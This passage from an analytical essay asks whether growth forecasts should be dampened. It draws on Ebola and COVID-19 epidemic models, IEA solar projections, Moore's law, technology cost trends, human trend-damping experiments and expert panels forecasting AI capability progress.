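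The projection may also have helped prevent the outcome it projected. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues say in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that CDC leaders and US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projection. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. They also cite an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between September 23 and October 31. They are CDC staff assessing CDC's own work, but it's plausible that the money and the extra beds saved many lives.

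The forecast can't have caused the decline in Liberia, though, because new cases there peaked in the week of September 14–20, according to CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), and the projection came out on September 26. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, also found that the outbreak slowed before the larger international response arrived, and thought this was probably due to social distancing, isolation of patients and changes to funerals. Meltzer and colleagues had listed changes of this kind among the limitations of their model, and suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their January figure was for almost five months ahead.

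Chowell and colleagues' own forecast was too low. They fitted a logistic curve to Liberia's cases that predicted a final total of about 5,000, with a 95% interval from 4,574 to 5,445. Liberia had already reported 6,878 cases by November 11, nine days before their paper appeared. Their curve was still far closer than the exponential, although they had the advantage of data from the slowdown. For Sierra Leone and Guinea, the fitted ceiling kept rising as new data came in, as the damped trend's ceiling also does when growth continues.

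The interval was probably narrow partly because the curve was fitted to running totals, in which each day's error carries over into the next. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that intervals for R₀ were about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to new cases. Forecasters who fit a sigmoid to cumulative counts can easily be very confident in a wrong forecast.

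### Growth curves for COVID-19

Blanco and colleagues compared several curves on the first COVID-19 wave in 28 countries, including an exponential, a quadratic and a Gompertz curve. In the quadratic, the total grows roughly with the square of time, much as it does in the generalised-growth model with p = 0.5. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided sigmoid that rises quickly and approaches its ceiling slowly.

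Up to about ten days ahead, the exponential and the quadratic were both fairly accurate. Further out, the exponential was hopeless. When Blanco and colleagues forecast the last day of each country's early phase from more than 14 days before, the exponential gave more than double the true total in 17 of the 28 countries. In 15 countries, at least one of its forecasts was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The quadratic's worst overestimate was a factor of 3.3. These are the forecasts for Portugal from its first ten days of data:

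| | Total cases on the final day |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 million |
| Quadratic | 24,957 |
| Gompertz | 18,953 |
| Reported | 23,683 |

Portugal has about 10 million inhabitants.

However, the design of the comparison favours the quadratic. Blanco and colleagues chose the early phase of each epidemic by looking for changes in the shape of the curve, and they ended the final-day test where the quadratic stopped fitting well, so it wasn't tested beyond that point. Even so, only about half of the outcomes up to ten days ahead fell within the quadratic's 95% intervals. In a tougher comparison with 18 other models on US data, it had an average error of 30% and beat eight of them.

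A good fit to the early data was little help in finding the ceiling on cases. The Gompertz curve fitted past cases better than the other curves did, but it still mostly forecast too few cases. It could not be fitted to the data for two countries. For India, it put the ceiling at 0.33% of the population, and confirmed cases passed that level before the end of 2020.

Harvey and Kattuman (2020) dampened the growth rate directly. In their models, the logarithm of the growth rate of total cases follows a downward trend. If that trend is a straight line, the growth rate shrinks by a constant fraction each day, as in the multiplicative damped trend. They also let the trend change over time, so that the forecast can adapt when behaviour or policy changes. They report good forecasts for the United Kingdom and Germany, even before cases had peaked. This shows that the method can work, but we can't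 tell from two countries how often it does.

Artzrouni used a simpler version with a fixed rate of shrinkage, and his forecasts depended heavily on that rate. He fitted the model to US deaths up to May 11, 2020, and considered two plausible values. The final toll would be 97,000 if the growth rate halved every 11 days, and 259,000 if it halved every 14 days. These values correspond to damping factors (φ) of 0.94 and 0.95 per day. The forecasts differed this much even though daily deaths had already peaked. The real toll passed both figures before the end of the year because new waves arrived that neither curve allowed for.

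Roach (2022), in *Empirical Model of Spring 2020 Decrease in Daily Confirmed COVID-19 Cases*, argues that an undampened exponential should be the standard against which epidemiologists judge every other short-term model, since it has only two parameters and a well-understood mechanism. Some COVID-19 models had more than twenty parameters, which makes it easy to fit noise. He describes the pandemic in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, as a series of exponential segments that each lasted one to four months. Forecasters should refit the curve after each break, and their best guess should be that the next segment will last about as long as the earlier ones.

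This is very close to the model McKenzie and Gardner used to justify the damped trend, in which straight segments end at random. Their assumption that the new slope averages zero also suits epidemics, because most of the breaks in King County turned a rise into a fall or the reverse. If segments last one to four months, a forecast for next week needs almost no dampening and a forecast for six months ahead needs a great deal. Roach's argument for the exponential in the short term is therefore compatible with the argument for dampening in the long term.

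His own example supports this. King County's daily cases started falling in late March 2020. Fitted to data up to May 2, the exponential had cases halving every 23 days and predicted 11 a day for June 30. Fitted to data up to June 16, it predicted 18. Fitted to only the last three weeks of that data, it predicted 37, with cases halving every 317 days, so the decline had practically stopped. Dampening a decline means predicting that it will slow down, which would have helped here.

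### Curves that bent too early

The most prominent failure in the other direction was the first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. It assumed that daily deaths would follow a bell-shaped curve, and took the timing of the peak from places such as Wuhan, where deaths had already levelled off. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, so this assumption fixed much of the predicted death toll in advance.

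Artzrouni recounts that in March 2020, IHME projected between 38,000 and 162,000 US deaths. In early April it lowered its central forecast to about 60,000 by the beginning of August, but the toll passed 60,000 before the end of April. In early May, IHME changed its model and raised the forecast to about 134,000, which was still too low. Deaths had peaked roughly when the model predicted, but then fell slowly. American measures stopped the growth but were too weak to produce the rapid fall seen in Wuhan.

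Forecasters of Pakistan's first wave made a similar mistake while cases were still rising. In *Using Simple Dynamic Analytic Framework to Characterize and Forecast Epidemics*, Tariq, Roosa and Chowell (2020) fitted two sigmoids to cases up to June 3 and forecast the next 20 days. The Richards curve, which starts out exponential and has an adjustable bend, predicted a downturn and about 58,000 new cases, but daily cases kept rising. The generalised logistic curve, which combines the p of the generalised-growth model with a ceiling, predicted about 83,000, and the true number fell within its interval of 59,000 to 105,000.

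Both curves had three parameters and were fitted to the same data. The Richards curve could fit the gradual slowing only as the approach to a ceiling, which it estimated at about 270,000 cases. The generalised logistic curve could fit the slowing with a p of 0.73, which left the ceiling almost undetermined, between 340,000 and 100 million cases. Slowing growth therefore didn't mean that a peak was near. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* warns that even the more flexible generalised logistic curve can put the peak too early, make the outbreak too short and underestimate cases before the inflection point.

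The largest body of evidence on turning points comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of US research teams every week. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Most teams beat a naive baseline overall, but they did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the 95% intervals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that combining the teams' forecasts gave the most consistent accuracy for deaths, as combining methods had in the M4 competition.

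*Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic* reports that in the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a model's performance in one phase was not a clear guide to its performance in the next, so picking whichever model had done best recently didn't clearly work. An exponential model looks very accurate until growth slows, and just afterwards a sigmoid does.

### Accuracy or caution

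During the pandemic, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether forecasts should be judged by how close they came to the outcome, the standard used so far in this section. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, objected above all to forecasts that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Many hospitals cleared their wards for patients who never came, while people with other illnesses went without care. Ioannidis and his co-authors wanted modellers to test their forecasts against real data, publish their failures and consider the harm done by the countermeasures.

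Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, replied that epidemic forecasts shouldn't be judged by the accuracy of a single number. Deaths from pandemics are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous outbreaks account for most of the total, so a record of small outbreaks or an average of past ones is little help in predicting the next. In their view, policy should guard against the extreme outcomes, and preparing for a disaster that doesn't happen isn't necessarily a mistake, just as people don't regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down.

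Suppose a hospital may need 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 beds, with equal probability. The median forecast is 400. If a missing bed does three times as much harm as an idle one, the hospital should prepare 800. If an idle bed does three times as much harm as a missing one, because it displaces other patients, the hospital should prepare 200. In general, if a missing bed does k times as much harm as an idle one, the hospital should prepare the smallest number of beds that has at least a k/(k + 1) chance of being enough.

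The probabilities are the same in both cases. If one kind of error would do more harm than the other, the hospital has a reason to change its plan, but the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast. A forecaster who quietly reports 800 as the expected number makes the hospital's decision for it and misleads other users, for whom the same errors would have different consequences. Ioannidis and his co-authors are right that forecasts should be accurate, and Taleb and his co-authors are right that a median is a poor basis for preparing for a pandemic. Publishing the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities serves both purposes.

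Some disagreement remains. If the tail is fat enough, nobody can estimate the probability of the worst outcomes well, and the calculation above depends on that probability. Precaution also has downsides that are hard to estimate. Blanco and colleagues point out that a forecast that is too low weakens the response, but that after an inflated forecast, useless or even harmful measures look as if they had worked when the predicted cases fail to appear. For example, a government could compare Liberia's 8,012 cases with the projected 226,000 and wrongly credit its own policy with the difference.

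### When dampening helped

Dampening made little difference to forecasts for the next week or ten days. The exponential was about as good as anything else, and it's easier to explain and refit. For forecasts between two weeks and about two months ahead, made during the growth phase, mild dampening without a ceiling was clearly better and sometimes avoided enormous errors. Beyond two months, the dampened curves were less absurd than the exponentials but still unreliable. Artzrouni's two estimates of US deaths differed by a factor of 2.7, and Sierra Leone had more Ebola cases than even the exponential had predicted.

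Forcing a curve to turn downwards was riskier than letting it flatten. IHME and the Richards curve both wrongly predicted a fall, but a slight slowing of growth, or a peak, could still be followed by many more cases. Forecasters had the least evidence at the start, when 10 to 15 days of data could not show whether growth was slowing. Any dampening at that stage had to be based on experience with other outbreaks.

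That experience helped because epidemics share a mechanism. People who see others dying change how they live, so fast growth tends to cause its own slowdown. Knowing the theoretical ceiling hardly helped, since COVID-19 and Ebola slowed when only a small share of the population had caught them. Epidemics therefore support dampening an AI forecast only to the extent that rapid progress in AI sets off a similar reaction or uses up something it needs.

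## Did dampening improve forecasts of technology?

Technology forecasts needed less dampening, on the whole, than epidemic forecasts. This is to be expected, because fast growth in an epidemic frightens people into stopping it, while fast progress in a technology tends to attract buyers, whose money pays for more progress. Forecasters who guessed how many people would buy a new product were usually far too optimistic. But those who extended a measured fall in costs showed no clear bias for about the first ten years, and some forecasters who assumed a slowdown made enormous errors.

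### Forecasts of what people would buy

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, made the best-known case for dampening technology forecasts in his book *Megamistakes* (1989). According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, he surveyed dozens of studies, including Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000* and predictions in the business press, and found that only about 20% of the forecasts were accurate and most of the others were too high. In a passage that Gardner quotes, Schnaars warned readers to be especially suspicious of forecasts based on accelerating growth, because those had led to the largest errors.

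But many of Schnaars's examples were not extrapolations. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years, but they were still below 300,000 in 1987. A 1969 study for AT&T forecast that Americans would have three million picture telephones by 1985, when hardly anyone had yet tried one. Goodyear hoped for a $6 billion business in moving sidewalks. These people were guessing how much customers would want something new, and had no measured trend to dampen. Schnaars's other advice, to ask who the customers are and whether the product is worth its price, would have helped them more than dampening.

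Schnaars made an exception for computers, where even boastful predictions had come true. He thought a forecast's accuracy depended less on how fast an industry was changing than on whether it kept changing in the same direction.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found the same exception. In 1967, Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but the share was about 80% in computing and communication and below about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computers' sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could rely on. This is weak evidence, because he had only one list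 of forecasts and came up with the explanation after seeing the grades. But it suggests that Schnaars's 20% is the wrong base rate for forecasts that extend a measured trend.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that in each edition's main scenario, the IEA raised the starting point for solar power to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Constant yearly additions mean that total capacity grows at a falling rate, so this was a drastic form of dampening.

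| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar capacity in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| 2002–2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW added |
| 2018, main scenario | Yearly additions decline until 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024, about six times as much as in 2018 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

The projections in the first two rows come from Energy Bulletin and from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), and the third from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The last comes from a pv magazine article by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who studied every edition from 1993 to 2022. Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, and Lopez and his co-authors want a fully renewable energy supply, so they had a motive to pick embarrassing comparisons. But errors of a factor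 of 10 to 50 are too big for selective comparisons alone to explain.

Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the IEA's defence that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". The main scenario showed where existing and announced policies would lead, much as the CDC's Ebola projection showed what would happen without new measures. But the IEA also publishes forecasts for the next year or two, and those have been too low as well. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that the IEA raised its forecast for renewable growth in 2021 by nearly 40% within a year, although the earlier forecast dated from the first months of the pandemic.

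Lopez and his co-authors also found that the same *Outlooks* were largely accurate about total energy demand. Energy demand grows slowly, so dampening hardly changes the forecast.

How much dampening would have been right for solar? The world installed about 1.4 GW in 2005 and 50 GW in 2015, so yearly installations were doubling about every 23 months. A forecaster extending that trend in 2015 would have got these figures for 2024:

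| Method | GW added in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Same additions every year | 50 |
| φ = 0.8 per year | 170 |
| φ = 0.9 per year | 360 |
| φ = 0.95 per year | 620 |
| No dampening | 1,250 |
| Actual | 593 |

Very mild dampening, with a parameter of 0.95, would have made the forecast almost perfect, but nobody in 2015 had a good reason to choose 0.95 over 0.9 or 1 (no dampening). The undampened forecast would have been too high by a factor of two, which is a serious error but much smaller than being too low by a factor of 12.

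Undampened forecasts of solar power could also go badly wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) extended the past growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity was about a fifth of the energy people used. Farmer and Lafond presented this forecast as a rough calculation and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. Solar panels can get cheaper for as long as engineers find improvements, but the rest of the energy system constrains how much of the energy supply solar can provide.

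### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast and said he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about the end of the decade. He attributed the past growth to larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts, and he expected it to slow because he thought better layouts could save little more space.

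He was roughly right. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium Pro had 5.5 million in 1995, an average of one doubling every 2.1 years. If the count had doubled every year, the Pentium Pro would have had 39 billion.

This is the best example of successful dampening in the history of technology, but Moore lowered the growth rate only once, to a level he could justify, and then held it constant, while the damped-trend method lowers it every period. If a forecaster in 1971 had started from yearly doubling and used a φ of 0.9 per year, the forecast could never have exceeded 512 times the starting value, or about 1.2 million transistors, a number Intel reached in 1989.

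Predictions that Moore's law was about to end did much worse. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that chip-makers could use light to print features much smaller than a micrometre, but chip-makers later used it to print features less than a tenth of that size. The doubling time did eventually lengthen again, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive put it at about two and a half years. A prediction in the 1980s that progress would slow down "at some point" would have come true, but only after about three decades.

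Having a specific reason wasn't enough, since the engineers who pointed to the limits of light had one too. They had found a real obstacle but underestimated how many ways there were around it. Moore's reason concerned a source of growth that he could measure, and he expected the other two sources to continue. His revision also satisfies the Golden Rule, because he had evidence that one cause of the trend was running out.

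### Forecasting 53 technologies from the past

Solar power and Moore's law are famous because their trends continued, so they may give too favourable a picture of trends in general. Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on a much larger sample, using the yearly cost of technologies from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. They ran backtests, using costs up to a past date to forecast later costs.

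They treated each technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + e_t

where μ is the average yearly change and e_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock shifts the cost permanently, so a bad year raises all later costs instead of fading away. The forecast for h years ahead is y_t + h·μ, a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no dampening. If the forecaster estimates μ from the last n yearly changes, the expected squared error is

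K²·(h + h²/n)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from a small error in the estimated trend, and it becomes the larger term at long range because the same error is added again every year.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Putting this into the formula with n = 5, the number they used in most of their tests, gives the factor by which a typical forecast is too high or too low:

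| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls by about 10% a year | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Cost halves every year | 1.8 | 5.6 | 20 | 240 |

When costs halve every year, an error of a factor of 20 amounts to 4.3 years of progress. The ten-year error for the slower technology amounts to about five years, so the two forecasts are about equally good at predicting when a cost will reach a certain level. The real errors were somewhat larger than the table suggests because good and bad years tended to come in runs, which roughly doubled the squared errors.

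The full test had 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

This is the most direct evidence on whether an ordinary technology trend needs dampening, and it suggests that the trend doesn't need it for the first decade. Straight-line forecasts of business data, by contrast, overshot within a year or two. The errors in the technology forecasts also shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased n from 4 to 16, about as much as they should if each technology's rate of improvement is stable. If the trends often broke and started again with a random slope, as in the model that justifies the damped trend, old data would be of little use.

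However, Farmer and Lafond didn't test dampened forecasts. Six years of data will sometimes cover an unusually good period for a technology, so a forecaster might do better by moving the trend part of the way towards what is normal for similar technologies. This is possible even though the undampened forecasts were unbiased on average.

The sample also makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A technology that improved for ten years and then stopped improving could be dropped for the same reason, although a forecaster in year ten would have extrapolated its progress and been wrong. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records stop around 1972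 because they come from a book published that year, so they don't show whether the trends continued through the oil crisis.

Only five of the 53 technologies halved in cost in under two years: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, took almost six years. The time horizon of AI systems has been doubling in well under a year, so the finding of no bias comes mostly from much slower trends.

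### Time or effort

In 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The usual interpretation of this rule, known as Wright's law, is that manufacturers learn by doing. A trend line plotted against dates instead makes it look as if time caused the progress.

Wright's law and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, give the same forecast if production grows exponentially, but different forecasts if production stops growing. Suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of total production, and total production has been doubling every two years. If that continues, the cost after ten years will be 33% of today's. If yearly production stays at today's level instead, total production will double only about twice, and the cost will still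 be 62% of today's. Wright's law therefore dampens a forecast by itself, but only if growth in the effort behind the progress slows.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly worse, though the gap widened a little at long range. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A law by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines time and production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Its extra flexibility mostly fitted noise, as it did in some of the epidemic models.

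The uncertainty in their forecasts grows quickly with time. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison with a random-walk version of both laws. Wright's law was again only slightly better, and when one law was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. This near-tie doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because the data contain few cases in which the laws disagree. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology that Nagy and colleagues studied, and it rarely fell much. The tests therefore give the least coverage to the case that would matter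 most for dampening, the end of a long boom in production.

Progress per unit of effort can also speed up. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but since about 2010 it has fallen by a larger percentage with each doubling of the total payload than it did before. A forecaster who had dampened the earlier trend would have adjusted the forecast in the wrong direction.

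### Contests between growth curves

None of the laws in these tests has a ceiling. Other researchers have compared curves that do, mostly to forecast how a new product spreads or replaces an older one. In 1993, Peg Young fitted nine growth curves to a range of technology series and concluded that forecasters should choose a curve based on the characteristics of their data. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam sorted 29 curves into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In tests on simulated data, identifying the right class was easier than identifying the best curve, and averaging the forecasts of several curves tended to work better than relying on one.

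A ceiling makes sense when forecasting the spread of telephones, because the number of households limits the market and forecasters can look that number up. A ceiling on performance is much harder to justify, because engineers may know how far one design can go but don't know what will replace it.

### One technology after another

Suppose each generation of a technology can improve performance tenfold before reaching its limits, and a new generation arrives every ten years. Each generation's performance follows a sigmoid, but the best available performance grows tenfold every decade. A forecaster who fits a sigmoid to the current generation may predict its limit exactly and still underestimate future performance, because the next generation will exceed that limit.

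Computer chips went through a change like this in the mid-2000s. Processors had been getting faster mainly by running at higher clock speeds, until they got too hot at around 3 to 4 billion cycles per second. Chip-makers then put several processors on each chip. Forecasts of clock speed needed a ceiling, unlike forecasts of calculations per dollar. Farmer and Lafond cite research suggesting that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so new generations of technology more than made up for the limits of earlier ones.

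A succession like this can stop, as it did for the airspeed record. A propeller plane set a record of 755 km/h in 1939. Jets reached 976 km/h in 1945 and 3,331 km/h in 1965. The SR-71 spy plane, whose engines worked partly like ramjets at top speed, raised the record to 3,530 km/h in 1976. That record still stands 50 years later.

Between 1945 and 1965 the record doubled about every 11 years. Extended to 2026, that trend gives about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Dampening the trend with a φ of 0.9 per year would have made the forecast level off at about 5,800 km/h, which is still too high but much closer to the actual record. By 1965 pilots had been setting records for about 60 years, so Lindy's Law would have given only a 14% chance of the trend ending within ten years.

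Faster flight was physically possible when the record stopped rising. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967. But missiles and satellites were taking over the work of the fastest military aircraft, and airlines had little use for such speeds.

Each generation of computers opened a larger market that helped pay for the next. Albright describes this as a loop in which falling costs make innovation cheaper and let more people contribute. Airspeed had no such loop because each gain cost more than the last and fewer customers wanted it. A forecaster in 1965 would have learned more by asking who would pay for the next aircraft than by fitting any curve to the speed records.

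### Which trends needed dampening

The growth rate alone was a poor guide to whether a forecast needed dampening. Transistor costs fell faster than almost anything else in Farmer and Lafond's sample and kept doing so for decades, while airspeed grew much more slowly and then stopped growing. What the series measured mattered more. Forecasts of costs and performance usually needed no dampening for about ten years. Forecasts of quantities such as installed solar capacity needed a little, because adoption eventually fills a market. Forecasts for a single design, such as processors with ever more cycles per second, needed a ceiling, which engineers could often estimate.

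Stronger dampening worked when forecasters could name something that was running out and say how much of the growth it had supplied. Moore could do this in 1975, and an aviation forecaster could in principle have done it for military budgets in 1965. The IEA's scenarios had no comparable reason for solar installations to stop growing in the year each new edition came out.

By these criteria, measures of AI capability look more like transistor counts than like picture telephones. They record what systems can already do, they have risen fairly steadily, and they don't depend on one design. The time-horizon series, which goes back to 2019, is also slightly longer than the six years of data used for most of Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. But AI developers have been raising their spending very quickly, and the technology data contain little evidence about what happens to a trend when such a boom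 ends.

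## Do human forecasters already dampen growth without being told to?

Human forecasters usually dampen growth without being told to. When people extend a steeply rising series by eye, their forecasts tend to fall below the trend, and most panels of experts have forecast slower progress in AI than occurred. Many AI forecasts come from someone's judgment instead of a formula, so they may already include the correction that a cautious reader is about to apply.

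### Experiments with graphs

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, ran three online experiments in which people acted as company advisers. Participants saw a graph of 50 past sales or profit figures and clicked on the screen to forecast the next eight. The figures followed a straight line or a smooth curve, with random noise added.

The second experiment used straight lines and paid extra for accuracy. Half of the lines were in a shallow set and half in a steep set, with two slopes in common, and each participant saw only one set. These are some of the average slopes that 243 people forecast, in pixels per period:

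| True slope | Forecast, little noise | Forecast, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 3.0, in the shallow set | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 3.0, in the steep set | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

For the steepest line, people's forecasts rose 13% too slowly when there was little noise and 21% too slowly when there was a lot. But they exaggerated the shallowest line, doubling its slope when there was a lot of noise. So people adjust trends towards a slope they consider normal, dampening only the steeper ones, and they adjust more when the data are noisy.

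Harvey and Reimers tested three explanations for that normal slope. The traditional one is that people start from the last data point and don't move far enough from it. This would make every forecast too flat, so it can't explain why people exaggerated the slope of the shallow lines.

Another possibility is that people drift towards the average of the graphs they saw during the experiment. The two rows for a slope of 3.0 support this, since people forecast the same line to rise faster when the other lines were steeper. To test whether this explained the whole effect, Harvey and Reimers showed each participant in the third experiment a single graph. These participants had seen no other graphs, but they still forecast too little growth for straight lines and accelerating curves, and slightly too much for curves levelling off.

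Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually fades. On this view, dampening is a sensible habit that fails in the laboratory because the experimenters' trends never fade.

The evidence for this third explanation is weaker than it looks. Averaging and too little adjustment could together explain almost all the results of the three experiments. The exception is the exaggerated growth in the single-graph experiment, which disappears if the analysis includes participants who made extreme forecasts. The dampening of straight lines and accelerating curves appears with or without those participants, so it is well established, though its cause is still uncertain.

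### Exponential growth

The habit causes the largest errors when growth is exponential, which people tend to underestimate. Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias. It can come from continuing a curve as a straight line, and in their single-graph experiment Harvey and Reimers found little sign that people's average forecasts curved at all. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and keeps adding 16 will forecast 112 five steps later, but the series will reach 1,024 if it keeps doubling.

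Experience seems to reduce the bias. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who showed people in Canada and Israel a table of food prices that had grown exponentially for four years. Both groups forecast prices that were too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, fell short by much less. How much people dampen growth may therefore depend on the growth rates they are used to.

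People who follow AI closely make the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% matches one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In early 2025 he also couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a mistake because the faster trend continued.

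### Expert panels on AI

The best current record of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

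In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Todd, a panel member, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

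The test had only 15 hard problems, though, according to a comment below the institute's article, so 33% means five solved. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the experts were asked about the best single model, and their forecasts were still far off.

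In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to those of the experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months left in the year. A single measurement of a time horizon is rough, so it would be premature to call the experts wrong.

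Their answers do show how strongly they dampen growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert didn't expect an 80% time horizon of 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling time of between two and a half and just over three years after December. The superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. These are medians from separate questions, and few panelists may have checked that their answers were consistent. Still, the experts' implied doubling time grew at least fourfold without anyone asking them to dampen growth.

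Todd's article, from October 2026, scores some of the panel's other questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but he forecast scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026.

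AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated it.

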